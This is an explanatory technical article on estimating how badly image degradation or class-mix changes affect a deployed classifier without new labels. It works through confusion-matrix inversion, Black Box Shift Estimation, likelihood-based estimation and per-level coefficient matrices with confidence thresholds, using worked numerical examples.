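# Estimating the Severity of Distribution Shift in Deployed Image Classifiers from Confusion Matrices, Without New Labels

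## What changes after deployment, and what can be seen without labels

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, kinds of vehicle, or healthy and diseased retinas. Its builders measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it gets right, on a test set that people have already labeled with the true classes. Once the classifier is in use, the pictures can change because of fog, an aging camera, or a new hospital scanner, or because one class becomes far more common than it was in the test set. The measured accuracy may no longer hold, and nobody can measure it again because the new pictures have no labels.

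One family of methods recovers part of the missing information from the classifier's own predictions, using a record made in advance of how the classifier confuses classes on clean images and on images degraded to known levels. *Detecting Data Drift in Image Classification Neural Networks*, a 2023 talk by Tragoudas, Senarathna and colleagues from Southern Illinois University Carbondale and the chip maker AMD, is the fullest public account of such a method.

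### What a classifier returns

A neural network that classifies images computes one score per class, z₁ to zₙ. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The network predicts the class with the largest pₖ, and that value is the confidence. For each image, the user gets a pair such as "cat, 0.93".

A prediction with confidence 0.93 may not have a 93% chance of being right, so average confidence is an unreliable estimate of accuracy even before anything has changed. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. On 1,000 held-out images, the mean confidence was 0.981 and the accuracy was 92.4%. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) reports a similar problem with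 CIFAR-10 vehicles. A control chart that tracks the match between confidence and outcome climbed without limit on the network's raw scores because they were miscalibrated from the start. Tragoudas and colleagues use confidence more modestly, to select which predictions to count.

In the confusion matrix, the entry in row i, column j is the share of test images from class j that the classifier assigns to class i. Each column sums to one. Many software libraries instead put true classes in the rows and predicted classes in the columns. The diagonal holds each class's recall, the share of its images that the classifier gets right.

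Gogulapati's network classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly, but recall ran from 83.7% for cats to 97.1% for automobiles. Cats and dogs were the worst pair. The test set has 1,000 images of each class, so the error counts convert directly into shares:

| Predicted class | True cats | True dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.837 | 0.067 |
| Dog | 0.066 | 0.896 |
| Any of the other eight | 0.097 | 0.037 |

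Errors like these distort a simple count of the classifier's answers. Suppose 1,000 new pictures contain 900 dogs and 100 cats. The classifier will answer "cat" for about 84 of the cats and about 60 of the dogs. That total of 144 overstates the number of cats by about 44%.

### Label shift and appearance shift

The class mix is the number or share of images in a stream that truly belong to each class. Label shift is a change in the class mix while images of each class look the same as before. Appearance shift is a change in how images of a given class look. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a data-checking library, illustrates label shift with a model trained on a collection in which half the pictures show a target, then deployed where targets are rare. Its example of appearance shift is a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime pictures and deployed in heavy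 fog.

For an image x of class y, label shift changes P(y) but not P(x|y), while appearance shift changes P(x|y). Column j of the confusion matrix depends only on what images of class j look like, so label shift leaves the matrix unchanged. It can still change the accuracy. Gogulapati's network, for example, would score 83.7% on a stream of only cats and 97.1% on a stream of only automobiles. Appearance shift changes the matrix, so the one measured on clean images no longer applies.

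Several terms are near-synonyms for appearance shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses "acquisition shift" for differences in scanner, resolution or contrast, and "manifestation shift" for differences in how a disease appears in the body. Both are appearance shifts because they change how images of a class look. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses the narrower term "measurement shift" for changes that one can undo by recovering the same visual features as before, such as noise over a picture of a frog or a new staining technique in a laboratory. The term excludes a collection in which "desk chair" means a different sort of object.

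The commonest label, though, is "covariate shift", and strictly defined it is something else. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, reserves it for a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, untouched. His example is the risk of lung cancer given smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but the risk that goes with a given habit stays put. There the input helps to cause the outcome. With pictures the arrow often points the other way: a cat in front of the camera causes cat-like pixels, and, in an example from Castro and colleagues, a melanoma confirmed by biopsy causes the look of the skin. (Where the label is only a doctor's reading of the image, they note, the image causes the label after all.)

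Storkey uses a separate term, domain shift, for a new camera or new lighting. The camera turns an unseen scene x₀ into an image x = f(x₀), and f changes. Since the class depends on the scene, the same pixels can indicate a different class under a different f. For example, in clear weather, perhaps only a distant truck produces a soft grey outline of a certain size. In fog, a nearby car can produce the same outline, so the probability of "truck" given those pixels drops. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gives a more extreme example, in which a red symbol halfway between a 4 and a 9 is certainly a 4 in one environment and certainly not a 4 in the other.

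The looser usage rests on the assumption that the mapping from image to label has not changed. DataEval classifies fog in vehicle images as covariate shift on this ground. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) classifies artificially corrupted photographs the same way, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) does so for a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photos and then applied to cartoons, although the textbook adds that the assumption is natural where the input causes the label. The assumption does little harm as long as a person could still name the object in every picture, but it breaks down in severe cases, where degradation makes pictures ambiguous.

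*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates which distributions each kind of shift changes and which it holds fixed, and finds that the literature often doesn't specify what happens to the others. For covariate shift, the unspecified distributions are P(y) and P(x|y). Anyone reusing a confusion matrix most needs to know whether P(x|y) has changed.

### Why the labels are missing

Castro and colleagues point out that labels cost money, both for expert annotation and for the laboratory tests that confirm a diagnosis. In *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) say that comparing a medical model's output with the true labels after deployment is attractive but often infeasible because those labels are unavailable. The same problem arises with radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar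 Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) sets out to estimate the error rate on radar echoes whose true classes nobody can observe in the field.

Late labels can be nearly as useless as none. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this on a simulated mental-health classifier that uses tabular data and receives 300 new records a day. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. When labels arrived at once, an alarm set to go off at a 5% drop did so soon after the decline began. With a week's delay, it went off several simulation steps later, at about 1.7 days a step. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off within the simulated period.

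Storkey argues that in most settings a practitioner would be negligent to deploy a model without checking it in its actual environment, and that even a few labels from there are very informative. This is sound advice even when label-free estimates are available. But labels gathered in one week reflect that week's conditions, such as the weather and the camera in use, so label-free methods are useful between these checks.

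### Three questions, and three meanings of "severe"

People often confuse three questions: whether anything has changed, what the class mix is now, and how bad the change is. A good answer to one can be useless for another.

A statistical test can check whether anything has changed by comparing a batch of new images with a reference batch. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, call this drift detection and distinguish it from drift understanding, which covers when the change happened, how severe it is and which inputs it affects. A positive test may reflect a change too small to matter, because even trivial differences become statistically significant with large batches. For this reason, one of DataEval's detectors caps the effective sample size at 75.

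A negative test may also mean little. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared tests on a classifier's outputs with tests on image features. The output tests were better at catching changes in how common a disease or other class was. But they caught only 25% of scanner changes in mammography, with 250 examinations per batch, while feature tests caught at least 80% with every feature extractor except one with random weights. Any method that uses only predictions shares this weakness. A shift that barely changes the outputs may be harmless, or it may cause errors that cancel out in the predicted class totals.

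The class mix is hard to establish for a related reason. If the network in the table above starts to answer "cat" more often, there may be more cats, or the dog images may have become blurrier. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a change in image characteristics can shift a model's outputs much as a change in disease prevalence does, and that a correction meant for label shift may badly damage the model's calibration when the scanner caused the change. They first estimate the new prevalence, then resample the reference images to match it and test again, counting any remaining difference as appearance shift. It is therefore hard to determine how the images' appearance changed without also determining the class mix.

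As for how bad the change is, writers mean at least three things by severity.

- **The physical level of degradation.** Tragoudas and colleagues express Gaussian noise by its variance. Their classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a validation accuracy of 99.10% and fell below 80% at a variance of 0.20. For salt-and-pepper noise the scale is the share of pixels affected, and for snow, fog and shadow it is a ladder of five levels. A number on one of these scales cannot be compared with a number on another.
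- **A distance between distributions.** Lu and colleagues define severity as Δ = δ(Pₜ(X, y), Pₜ₊₁(X, y)), where δ is some measure of the discrepancy between the data before and after. The value depends on the measure chosen.
- **The accuracy lost.** This is what the user of a classifier usually cares about. Dombrowski and colleagues treat severity this way and turn, once a test has found drift, to methods that estimate accuracy without labels. Lu and colleagues accept a fall in accuracy only as an indirect measure.

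These quantities can easily change independently of one another. If a CIFAR-10 stream fills up with automobiles, the distance is large, the images are not physically degraded, and the accuracy of Gogulapati's network goes up. The same noise also affects classes unequally. At a variance of 0.08 in the MNIST experiment, 86% of predictions for the digit 0 had confidence above 0.98, compared with under 44% for both 1 and 9, so one noise level can do very different amounts of damage to two streams with different class mixes. Distance can also be a poor proxy for harm. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, alerts based on the largest divergence among 22 input features appeared even before the drift began and did not follow the drift's size.

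Tragoudas and colleagues estimate the physical level. Below, "severity level" means one step on a physical scale like theirs, and estimating lost accuracy requires a further calculation.

### The procedure in five steps

1. **Measure the matrices.** Before deployment, the engineers degrade labelled images by each type of degradation at each severity level and run the classifier on them. For every combination they store a coefficient matrix, which is a confusion matrix that counts only predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Predictions below it are withheld, so the columns sum to less than one. Tragoudas and colleagues used 7,500 images for this stage.

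2. **Count the predictions.** In use, the system collects a window of T recent images and counts how many it assigns to each class with confidence above the threshold. Call the counts y₁ to yₙ. The thresholds can differ between severity levels, in which case each stored matrix needs its own count.

3. **Solve.** Each stored matrix A now serves as a candidate matrix, a possible explanation of the stream. For each one the system solves the linear equations y = Ax, where x₁ to xₙ are the numbers of images per class that would have produced the counts.

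4. **Choose a level.** The solved numbers ought to add up to T. The total-count error, E = T − (x₁ + … + xₙ), is the shortfall, and the candidate whose error is closest to zero wins. Suppose 98% of predictions in every class clear the threshold on clean images, and 75% at a certain noise level. A window of 1,000 noisy images then yields 750 counted predictions. The clean matrix accounts for only 765 images and leaves an error of 235, whereas the matrix for that noise level accounts for all 1,000.

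5. **Report.** The output is a type of degradation, a severity level and a class mix for the window. If the engineers also stored the recalls for that level, they can weight them by the class mix to predict the accuracy.

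## Recovering the class mix from predicted counts

Solving y = Ax is the oldest part of the procedure. Epidemiologists used it to correct the results of imperfect disease tests decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. With enough images, it gives the right class mix as long as the confusion matrix still describes the classifier's errors on the stream.

### Why the counts depend linearly on the mix

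Entry Aᵢⱼ of the confusion matrix is the probability that the classifier predicts class i for an image of class j. A prediction of "cat" can come from a cat, a dog or an image of any other class, and these cases exclude one another. The law of total probability adds them up:

P(predicted i) = Σⱼ P(predicted i | true j) × P(true j)

Multiplying both sides by T, the number of images in the window, turns the probabilities into counts. The left side becomes yᵢ, the expected number of predictions of class i, and T × P(true j) becomes xⱼ, the number of images that truly belong to class j:

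yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ, or y = Ax

Here x and y are lists of counts, whereas in P(x|y) they stood for one image and its label. With n classes there are n equations and n unknowns, so x = A⁻¹y if A has an inverse. In a real window, the predicted counts vary around Ax by chance, so the solved mix varies too.

Each column of a full confusion matrix sums to one, so adding the n equations together shows that the solved class counts always add up to T, the number of predictions, whether or not the matrix is correct. The total-count error is therefore always zero and cannot be used to distinguish severity levels. It becomes informative only when the system withholds low-confidence predictions, as in the work of Tragoudas and colleagues, because the columns then sum to less than one.

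### The assumptions

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proposed the best-known modern version of the method, Black Box Shift Estimation, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They proposed it for any classifier whose inner workings can't be inspected. They assume that images of each class look the same as when the engineers measured A, that every class in the stream also occurs in the labelled data, and that A is invertible.

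The assumption about appearance is what allows an old matrix to describe a new stream. The lemma behind it states that label shift leaves A unchanged. To prove it, write v for an image. The classifier's prediction depends on the true class only through the image, so

P(predicted i | true j) = Σᵥ P(predicted i | v) × P(v | true j)

The first factor depends only on the classifier, which has not been retrained. For an ordinary network, it is 1 if the network assigns v to class i and 0 otherwise. The second factor describes the appearance of class j, which by definition does not change under label shift. Since neither factor changes, the sum stays the same.

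The proof also works if the output is something other than a class. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, state the lemma for any function of the image. "Class i with confidence above 0.98" is such a function, so the lemma also covers coefficient matrices. Fog or noise breaks the proof by changing the second factor.

New classes cause a failure that is harder to detect. If zebras reach a cat-and-dog classifier, it will label each of them a cat or a dog, and the solution will divide the zebras between the two classes. With a full confusion matrix, the estimated counts will still add up to T, so the total won't reveal the error.

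Invertibility means that no two different mixes produce the same expected counts. It fails if the classifier treats two classes identically. Lipton and colleagues say that it holds in the typical case where the classifier predicts each class more often for images of that class than for images of any other. This is true for two or three classes, but it can fail with four. One counterexample is the matrix with columns (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.3), (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.6). The diagonal entry is the largest in every row, yet an even mix of the first two classes and an even mix of the last two both give predicted shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. A safer condition is that every recall exceeds 50%, which guarantees that a full confusion matrix is invertible. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network, whose worst recall was 83.7%, meets this condition.

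### A two-class example

Suppose a classifier gets 98% of cats and 97% of dogs right. The columns of A are (0.98, 0.02) for cats and (0.03, 0.97) for dogs. A window of 1,000 images arrives with 700 cats and 300 dogs. The expected counts are

y₁ = 0.98 × 700 + 0.03 × 300 = 686 + 9 = 695

y₂ = 0.02 × 700 + 0.97 × 300 = 14 + 291 = 305

The system sees only the 695 and the 305. The determinant of A is 0.98 × 0.97 − 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.95, and inverting the matrix gives

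x₁ = (0.97 × 695 − 0.03 × 305) / 0.95 = 665 / 0.95 = 700

x₂ = (0.98 × 305 − 0.02 × 695) / 0.95 = 285 / 0.95 = 300

The correction is small here because the 14 cats labelled as dogs nearly cancel the 9 dogs labelled as cats. With 600 cats and 400 dogs, they would cancel exactly, at 12 errors each way. With 50 cats and 950 dogs, however, the classifier would label about 77.5 images as cats, which is 55% too many, and the same matrix would correct that count to 50.

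### From disease tests to neural networks

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Let s be the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and c its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. If a share p of the population is sick, the share of positive tests is q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p). Solving for p gives

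p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is y = Ax, where A has columns (s, 1 − s) and (1 − c, c), and the denominator is the determinant of A. When s = 1 − c, the denominator is zero. Sick and healthy people are then equally likely to test positive, so the test results contain no information about p.

Even a good test can need a large correction when the disease is rare. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the formula to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and had been negative for 31 of 32 uninfected women. At that specificity, about seven of 225 women would test positive even if none had HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity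 was estimated from only 32 women. A stored confusion matrix has the same weakness if some of its columns come from few images.

Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, used the same two-class correction in text classification, for tasks such as estimating how many news articles each month concern terrorism. His adjusted count is

actual positives = (observed positives − FPR × total) / (TPR − FPR)

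where TPR is the recall of the positive class and FPR is the share of negatives that the classifier calls positive. For the cats above, (695 − 0.03 × 1,000) / (0.98 − 0.03) is again 700.

Forman compared the adjusted count with plain counting on 21 text-classification tasks, varying the make-up of the training and test sets independently. In one comparison, where every test set had 20% positives, the adjusted count converged on 20% as the training set gained positives, while the plain count kept shifting with the training mix. Plain counting did best with about 30% positives in training, so matching the training mix to the test mix did not correct its error either. With only ten positive training examples, both methods badly underestimated the share of positives.

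By then the multi-class version was already in use in machine learning. In *Classification on Data with Biased Class Distribution*, Vucetic and Obradovic inverted the full matrix in work motivated by the question of how many proteins lack a fixed structure. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, already described the matrix method as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues learned of this earlier work, which they trace to a 1966 epidemiology paper, only after submitting their own paper. They added a proof that the estimate converges on the true mix, along with error bounds and tests on images.

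Their version solves for weights instead of counts. The weight wⱼ is the share of class j in the new stream divided by its share in the labelled data, so a weight of 2 means the class has become twice as common. They replace A with a matrix C, where Cᵢⱼ is the share of all labelled images that belong to class j and receive the prediction i. Since Cᵢⱼ is Aᵢⱼ times the old share of class j, the system Cw = y/T has the same solution in different units.

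For the MNIST experiments, they trained a small network (256 hidden units, five passes through the data) on half of the training images and measured its confusion matrix on the other half. The classes were equally common in the labelled data. They drew the new class mixes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to one, with its parameter α set to 0.1, 1 and 10, where smaller values give more lopsided mixes. In one example with α = 0.1, one class made up 44% of the images and three of the ten classes had practically none, while with α = 10 the shares ran from 5.8% to 13.0%.

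The comparison method, kernel mean matching, tries to match the images themselves instead of the predictions. It has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per image, which limited it to about 8,000 images. The researchers averaged over 20 runs of their own method, Black Box Shift Estimation, and five of kernel mean matching, which is slower. They only plotted the squared errors in the weights, and the curves show the error of Black Box Shift Estimation falling faster as the dataset grows.

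On CIFAR-10 they used the same kind of network, trained for ten passes over the data. In one series they gave a single class a share between 0 and 100%, in steps of 10 points, and averaged the results over the ten choices of class. In another they drew 20 Dirichlet mixes for each α between 0.001 and 1,000. For both series they reported the accuracy of a classifier retrained with the estimated weights, but not the estimation error. The paper therefore has direct evidence of accurate class mixes only for handwritten digits. Its evidence for photographs is indirect, but later work reports the estimation error for them.

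### Averaged probabilities instead of predictions

A hard prediction keeps only the most probable class and discards the probabilities. An image with probabilities of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog" counts as one full cat, as does an image with 0.99 for "cat". The soft variant adds up the probabilities instead, so the first image contributes 0.51 to the cat total and 0.49 to the dog total. Entry Aᵢⱼ becomes the average probability that the network assigns to class i on images of class j. The lemma applies unchanged because the probabilities are also a function of the image.

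The soft matrix helps when the hard one is not invertible. A classifier may never predict a rare class, which leaves a row of zeros in the hard matrix, but the average probability it assigns to that class can still be higher on images of that class than on others. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the soft matrix in this case, or merging the classes that cause the problem and estimating only their combined share.

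Averaging the probabilities without solving for the class mix does not work. Forman rejected the idea because the probabilities depend on the class mix in the training data. In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) compared six methods on five image collections, and uncorrected averaging came last on all five, behind even a plain count of predictions.

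### When the solution is negative

The formula x = A⁻¹y can produce negative counts. Vucetic and Obradovic give the example of a classifier that labels 80% of each of two classes correctly and assigns 90% of a stream to the first class. Even if the whole stream belonged to the first class, the classifier should assign only 80% to it. Applying the inverse matrix therefore yields shares of 117% and −17%.

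A small window can produce a negative estimate by chance, especially when a class is almost absent. But a negative estimate can also mean that the matrix is wrong, and silently correcting it hides that warning. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible prevalence shows that the assumed sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with the data, perhaps because the validation study does not apply to the new population.

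Forman corrects impossible estimates by limiting them to the range from zero to the total. Vucetic and Obradovic estimate the mix by repeatedly resampling the data, and they discard every resample that gives an impossible share. A more principled approach is non-negative least squares, which finds the x with no negative entries that minimises ‖y − Ax‖², the squared mismatch between observed and implied counts. Garg and colleagues' formulation also requires the shares to add up to one.

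If 1,000 images produce the counts 900 and 100 in the example above, non-negative least squares returns 1,088 images of the first class and none of the second. Forcing the total to 1,000 gives a more sensible class mix, but it also sets the total-count error to zero for every candidate matrix, so this error can't be used to choose a severity level. A system can avoid this problem by choosing the level before fixing the total.

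### The likelihood method

Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses each image's probabilities to estimate the class mix under which the observed images are most likely. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations, and starts with the training data's class mix as its guess. For each image, the algorithm multiplies the probability of class i by the ratio of the guessed share of class i to its share in training, then rescales the image's probabilities to add up to one. The average of these adjusted probabilities over all images becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess settles.

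For example, a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs might give an image probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". If the current guess is 20% cats, the factors are 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for "cat" and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for "dog". The products are 0.24 and 0.64, so the adjusted probability of "cat" is 0.24 / 0.88, or 27%.

In a test on artificial data with two equally common training classes, the likelihood method estimated the class shares more accurately than the confusion matrix did. When the true share of one class was 10%, the likelihood estimates averaged 14.7% and the matrix estimates 18.1%. When it was 90%, they averaged 85.6% and 80.9%. The test wasn't fair to the matrix, though, because the researchers measured it on the network's training set, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data. Their reported accuracies imply that a plain count of predictions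 would also have given about 18% in the first case, so the matrix corrected almost nothing. Engineers who store matrices for later use should measure them on images the network has not trained on.

The likelihood method needs calibrated probabilities. Among images given the same list of class probabilities, the share of each class should match its listed probability, so 80% of images given 0.8 for "cat" should be cats. Suppose a network classifies 80% of cats and 80% of dogs correctly but always reports a confidence of 0.95. In a stream of 100 cats and 900 dogs, it will predict "cat" 80 + 180 = 260 times. The matrix method uses the real error rate of 20% and recovers (260 − 200) / 0.6 = 100 cats. The likelihood method assumes an error rate of 5% and estimates (260 − 50) / 0.9, or about 233 cats.

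Garg and colleagues proved that the likelihood method converges on the true mix if the classifier is calibrated and its soft matrix is invertible. They also gave a two-class case, much like this one, in which the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so in practice the method needs a recalibration step on labelled images. With that step, its mean squared error on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10 was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the matrix methods, depending on the size of the shift.

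They also tested the likelihood method with only the coarse probabilities from a confusion matrix, such as the share of cats among images the classifier labelled "cat". It then did about as well as Black Box Shift Estimation. Its advantage therefore comes from the finer detail in the calibrated probabilities, and maximising a likelihood contributes little by itself.

### The incremental prior update of April 2026

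Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, start with the images the network is most confident about. They use the lowest recall of any class as the cut-off. If that is 84%, they accept the top label for the most confident 84% of the stream and tally the classes. They then work through the remaining images from most to least confident. For each one, they adjust the probabilities to the current tally, using the same multiplication as in the likelihood method, and add the new top label to the tally. In a last pass, they apply the final tally to every image.

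They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on MNIST with a small network like that of Lipton and colleagues, drawing 50 random class mixes for each setting. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights in thousandths, with 2,500 labelled validation images for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for MNIST. The table's matrix rows use a regularised version of Black Box Shift Estimation, which pulls the weights towards 1. Vector scaling recalibrates by fitting a separate factor and offset for each class.

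| Method | Recalibration | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, α = 10 | MNIST, α = 0.1 | MNIST, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | none | 50.1 | 1.30 | 12.0 | 0.48 |
| Matrix, hard predictions | none | 3.85 | 1.15 | 2.58 | 0.57 |
| Matrix, averaged probabilities | none | 5.27 | 1.62 | 2.62 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood | none | 14.06 | 1.45 | 2.99 | 0.66 |
| Incremental update | none | 12.62 | 1.08 | 3.14 | 0.67 |
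| Matrix, averaged probabilities | vector scaling | 4.07 | 1.26 | 2.73 | 0.68 |
| Likelihood | vector scaling | 0.89 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Incremental update | vector scaling | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

When the labelled data has ten equally common classes, an error of 50.1 thousandths means a class's estimated share is typically off by 2.2 percentage points. The hard matrix reduces this to about 0.6 points, and the best recalibrated method to about 0.3.

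The confusion matrix is clearly the best choice for an uncalibrated network facing a large shift on CIFAR-10, but this result depends partly on how the researchers turned estimated class shares into weights. They divided by the network's average probabilities on the validation set. They report that dividing by the actual class shares instead lets both of the newer methods beat the matrix, even without calibration.

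According to the abstract, the incremental update consistently outperforms the likelihood method. It did so in all 36 comparisons with vector scaling or with a simpler recalibration that fits one common factor and an offset for each class. But it did worse in all nine MNIST comparisons with plain temperature scaling, which fits only the common factor. When the class mix on MNIST barely changed, a plain count had a lower error than every method in the table, because each correction adds noise.

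The incremental update also ends by counting top labels, without using a confusion matrix to correct the counts. Suppose the cat-and-dog network with 80% recall now reports a calibrated confidence of 0.8 for each image. The likelihood method correctly estimates 100 cats, but the incremental update stays at 260 because its adjustments are too small to change any image's top label. This network is much less accurate than the incremental update assumes, but degraded images can reduce a good network's accuracy to this level.

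Methods that use the full probabilities also did better in the larger comparison by Moreo and colleagues, which covers 42 datasets and leaves out the incremental update. On the image collections, with recalibrated networks, the average rank among six methods was 4.8 for plain counting, 4.2 for the matrix method and 2.0 for the likelihood method. The researchers' own method ranked best, at 1.6. It models how each class's probability lists are distributed, then finds the class mix that best fits the stream.

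These experiments changed only the class mix and did not degrade the images. Degradation can make both a network's calibration and its confusion matrix inaccurate. To use the likelihood method at several severity levels, engineers would have to recalibrate the network on labelled, degraded images at each level. The matrix method also needs labelled images at each level, but only to fill in a table of error rates.

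## Measuring confusion matrices for each kind and level of image degradation

A confusion matrix measured on clean images gives wrong class counts once the images degrade, and nothing in the output has to look odd. Take the cat-and-dog classifier whose clean matrix has columns (0.98, 0.02) and (0.03, 0.97). Suppose that in fog it still gets 95% of cats right but labels 30% of dogs as cats, so the columns become (0.95, 0.05) and (0.30, 0.70). A foggy window with 500 cats and 500 dogs produces these counts:

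y₁ = 0.95 × 500 + 0.30 × 500 = 625

y₂ = 0.05 × 500 + 0.70 × 500 = 375

Solving with the clean matrix gives

x₁ = (0.97 × 625 − 0.03 × 375) / 0.95 ≈ 626

x₂ = (0.98 × 375 − 0.02 × 625) / 0.95 ≈ 374

The system would report a jump in the share of cats when there was none. Both numbers are positive and add up to 1,000, so they pass the obvious checks. Weighting the clean recalls by this mix would give a predicted accuracy of 97.6%, when the true figure is 82.5%. Applying the fog matrix to the same counts, 625 and 375, gives 500 and 500.

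Degradation can also lower accuracy without changing the prediction counts. If the classifier mislabelled 20% of the cats as dogs and 20% of the dogs as cats, the same window would still yield 500 predictions of each. Applying the clean matrix would give about 495 and 505, which would barely reflect the drop in accuracy to 80%. The network would probably be less confident, though, which is why the method of Tragoudas and colleagues measures confidence as well as confusion.

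### Degrading labelled images

Because the stream can't be labelled, engineers can instead degrade images whose labels they already have. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 after noise is added, so they can use the same labelled collection for every type and level of degradation.

Tragoudas and colleagues simulated three kinds of noise on MNIST digits. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.04 means a typical change of 0.2, and a variance of 0.20 means about 0.45. Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of photons at a sensor. It is worse when fewer photons arrive, so its level is given as 1/λ, where λ is the average number of arrivals. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a share p of the pixels black or white. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they simulated snow, fog and shadow instead.

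Engineers can also use an existing set of degradations such as CIFAR-10-C, a public test set that applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images at five levels each. One matrix for each combination, plus one for clean images, makes 76 matrices of 100 entries each, which fit easily on a small device. Filling each matrix from 7,500 images takes 570,000 runs of the classifier in total, all before deployment.

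In such a collection, the same level can affect a classifier very differently depending on the corruption. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, ran an unmodified ResNet-26 on all 15 corruptions at the highest level, 5. Its accuracy was 27.1% with impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise, and 91.9% with zoom blur. Five levels may be too few for impulse noise, because the confusion matrix changes so much from one level to the next. Five may be too many for zoom blur, because if the classifier hardly reacts, neighbouring matrices are nearly identical and can't be told apart using the stream. It makes more sense to space the levels by their effect on the classifier than to use the published levels.

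The labelled images also need to resemble the stream in every respect other than the degradation. A column of the matrix is an average over all images of a class, and degradation affects some of those images more than others. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, applied the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10 at levels 1, 3 and 5 and used four networks to label the results. In all 45 settings, the probabilities of the wrong labels differed between images of the same class. So a column measured mostly on close-ups of dogs may be wrong for a stream of distant dogs, even if the fog is the same.

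### Setting the thresholds

For every type and level of degradation, the engineers record each image's predicted class and confidence. They then group the predictions by class and compute a cumulative distribution function, F(t), for each group. F(t) is the share of predictions with confidence t or lower, so 1 − F(t) is the share above t. Noise tends to lower confidence, so F(t) usually rises as the noise level increases.

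The threshold for a class at a given level is the value of t where the curves of adjacent levels are farthest apart. The gap between two curves at any t equals the difference between their shares of predictions above t, so the threshold is the value at which one more step of noise changes the share of predictions above it the most.

The size of that difference depends heavily on the class. For the digit 1, 98.9% of predictions pass a threshold of 0.98 on clean images, 87.0% at a noise variance of 0.04 and 43.7% at 0.08. Raising the variance from 0.04 to 0.08 therefore lowers the share by 43 percentage points, compared with nine for the digit 0. This makes a window full of zeros much weaker evidence about the noise level than a window full of ones.

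Tragoudas and colleagues store the results in two lookup tables. The threshold dictionary holds a threshold for each class, type and level. The expected percentage table has the same layout and holds the share of predictions that exceeded the threshold during set-up. Here are both for three of the ten digits under Gaussian noise, with the thresholds in brackets:

| Noise variance | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 9 |
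|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% (0.98) | 98.9% (0.98) | 95.7% (0.98) |
| 0.04 | 95.4% (0.98) | 87.0% (0.98) | 76.8% (0.98) |
| 0.08 | 86.0% (0.98) | 43.7% (0.98) | 43.7% (0.98) |
| 0.12 | 71.1% (0.98) | 32.8% (0.94) | 47.2% (0.89) |
| 0.16 | 56.1% (0.98) | 56.4% (0.71) | 50.6% (0.76) |
| 0.20 | 43.2% (0.98) | 7.5% (0.98) | 10.2% (0.98) |

The percentages for the digit 1 fall, rise at a variance of 0.16, and fall again. The threshold had dropped from 0.94 to 0.71, so more predictions could exceed it, and the rise doesn't mean the network regained confidence. An expected percentage can only be interpreted together with its own threshold.

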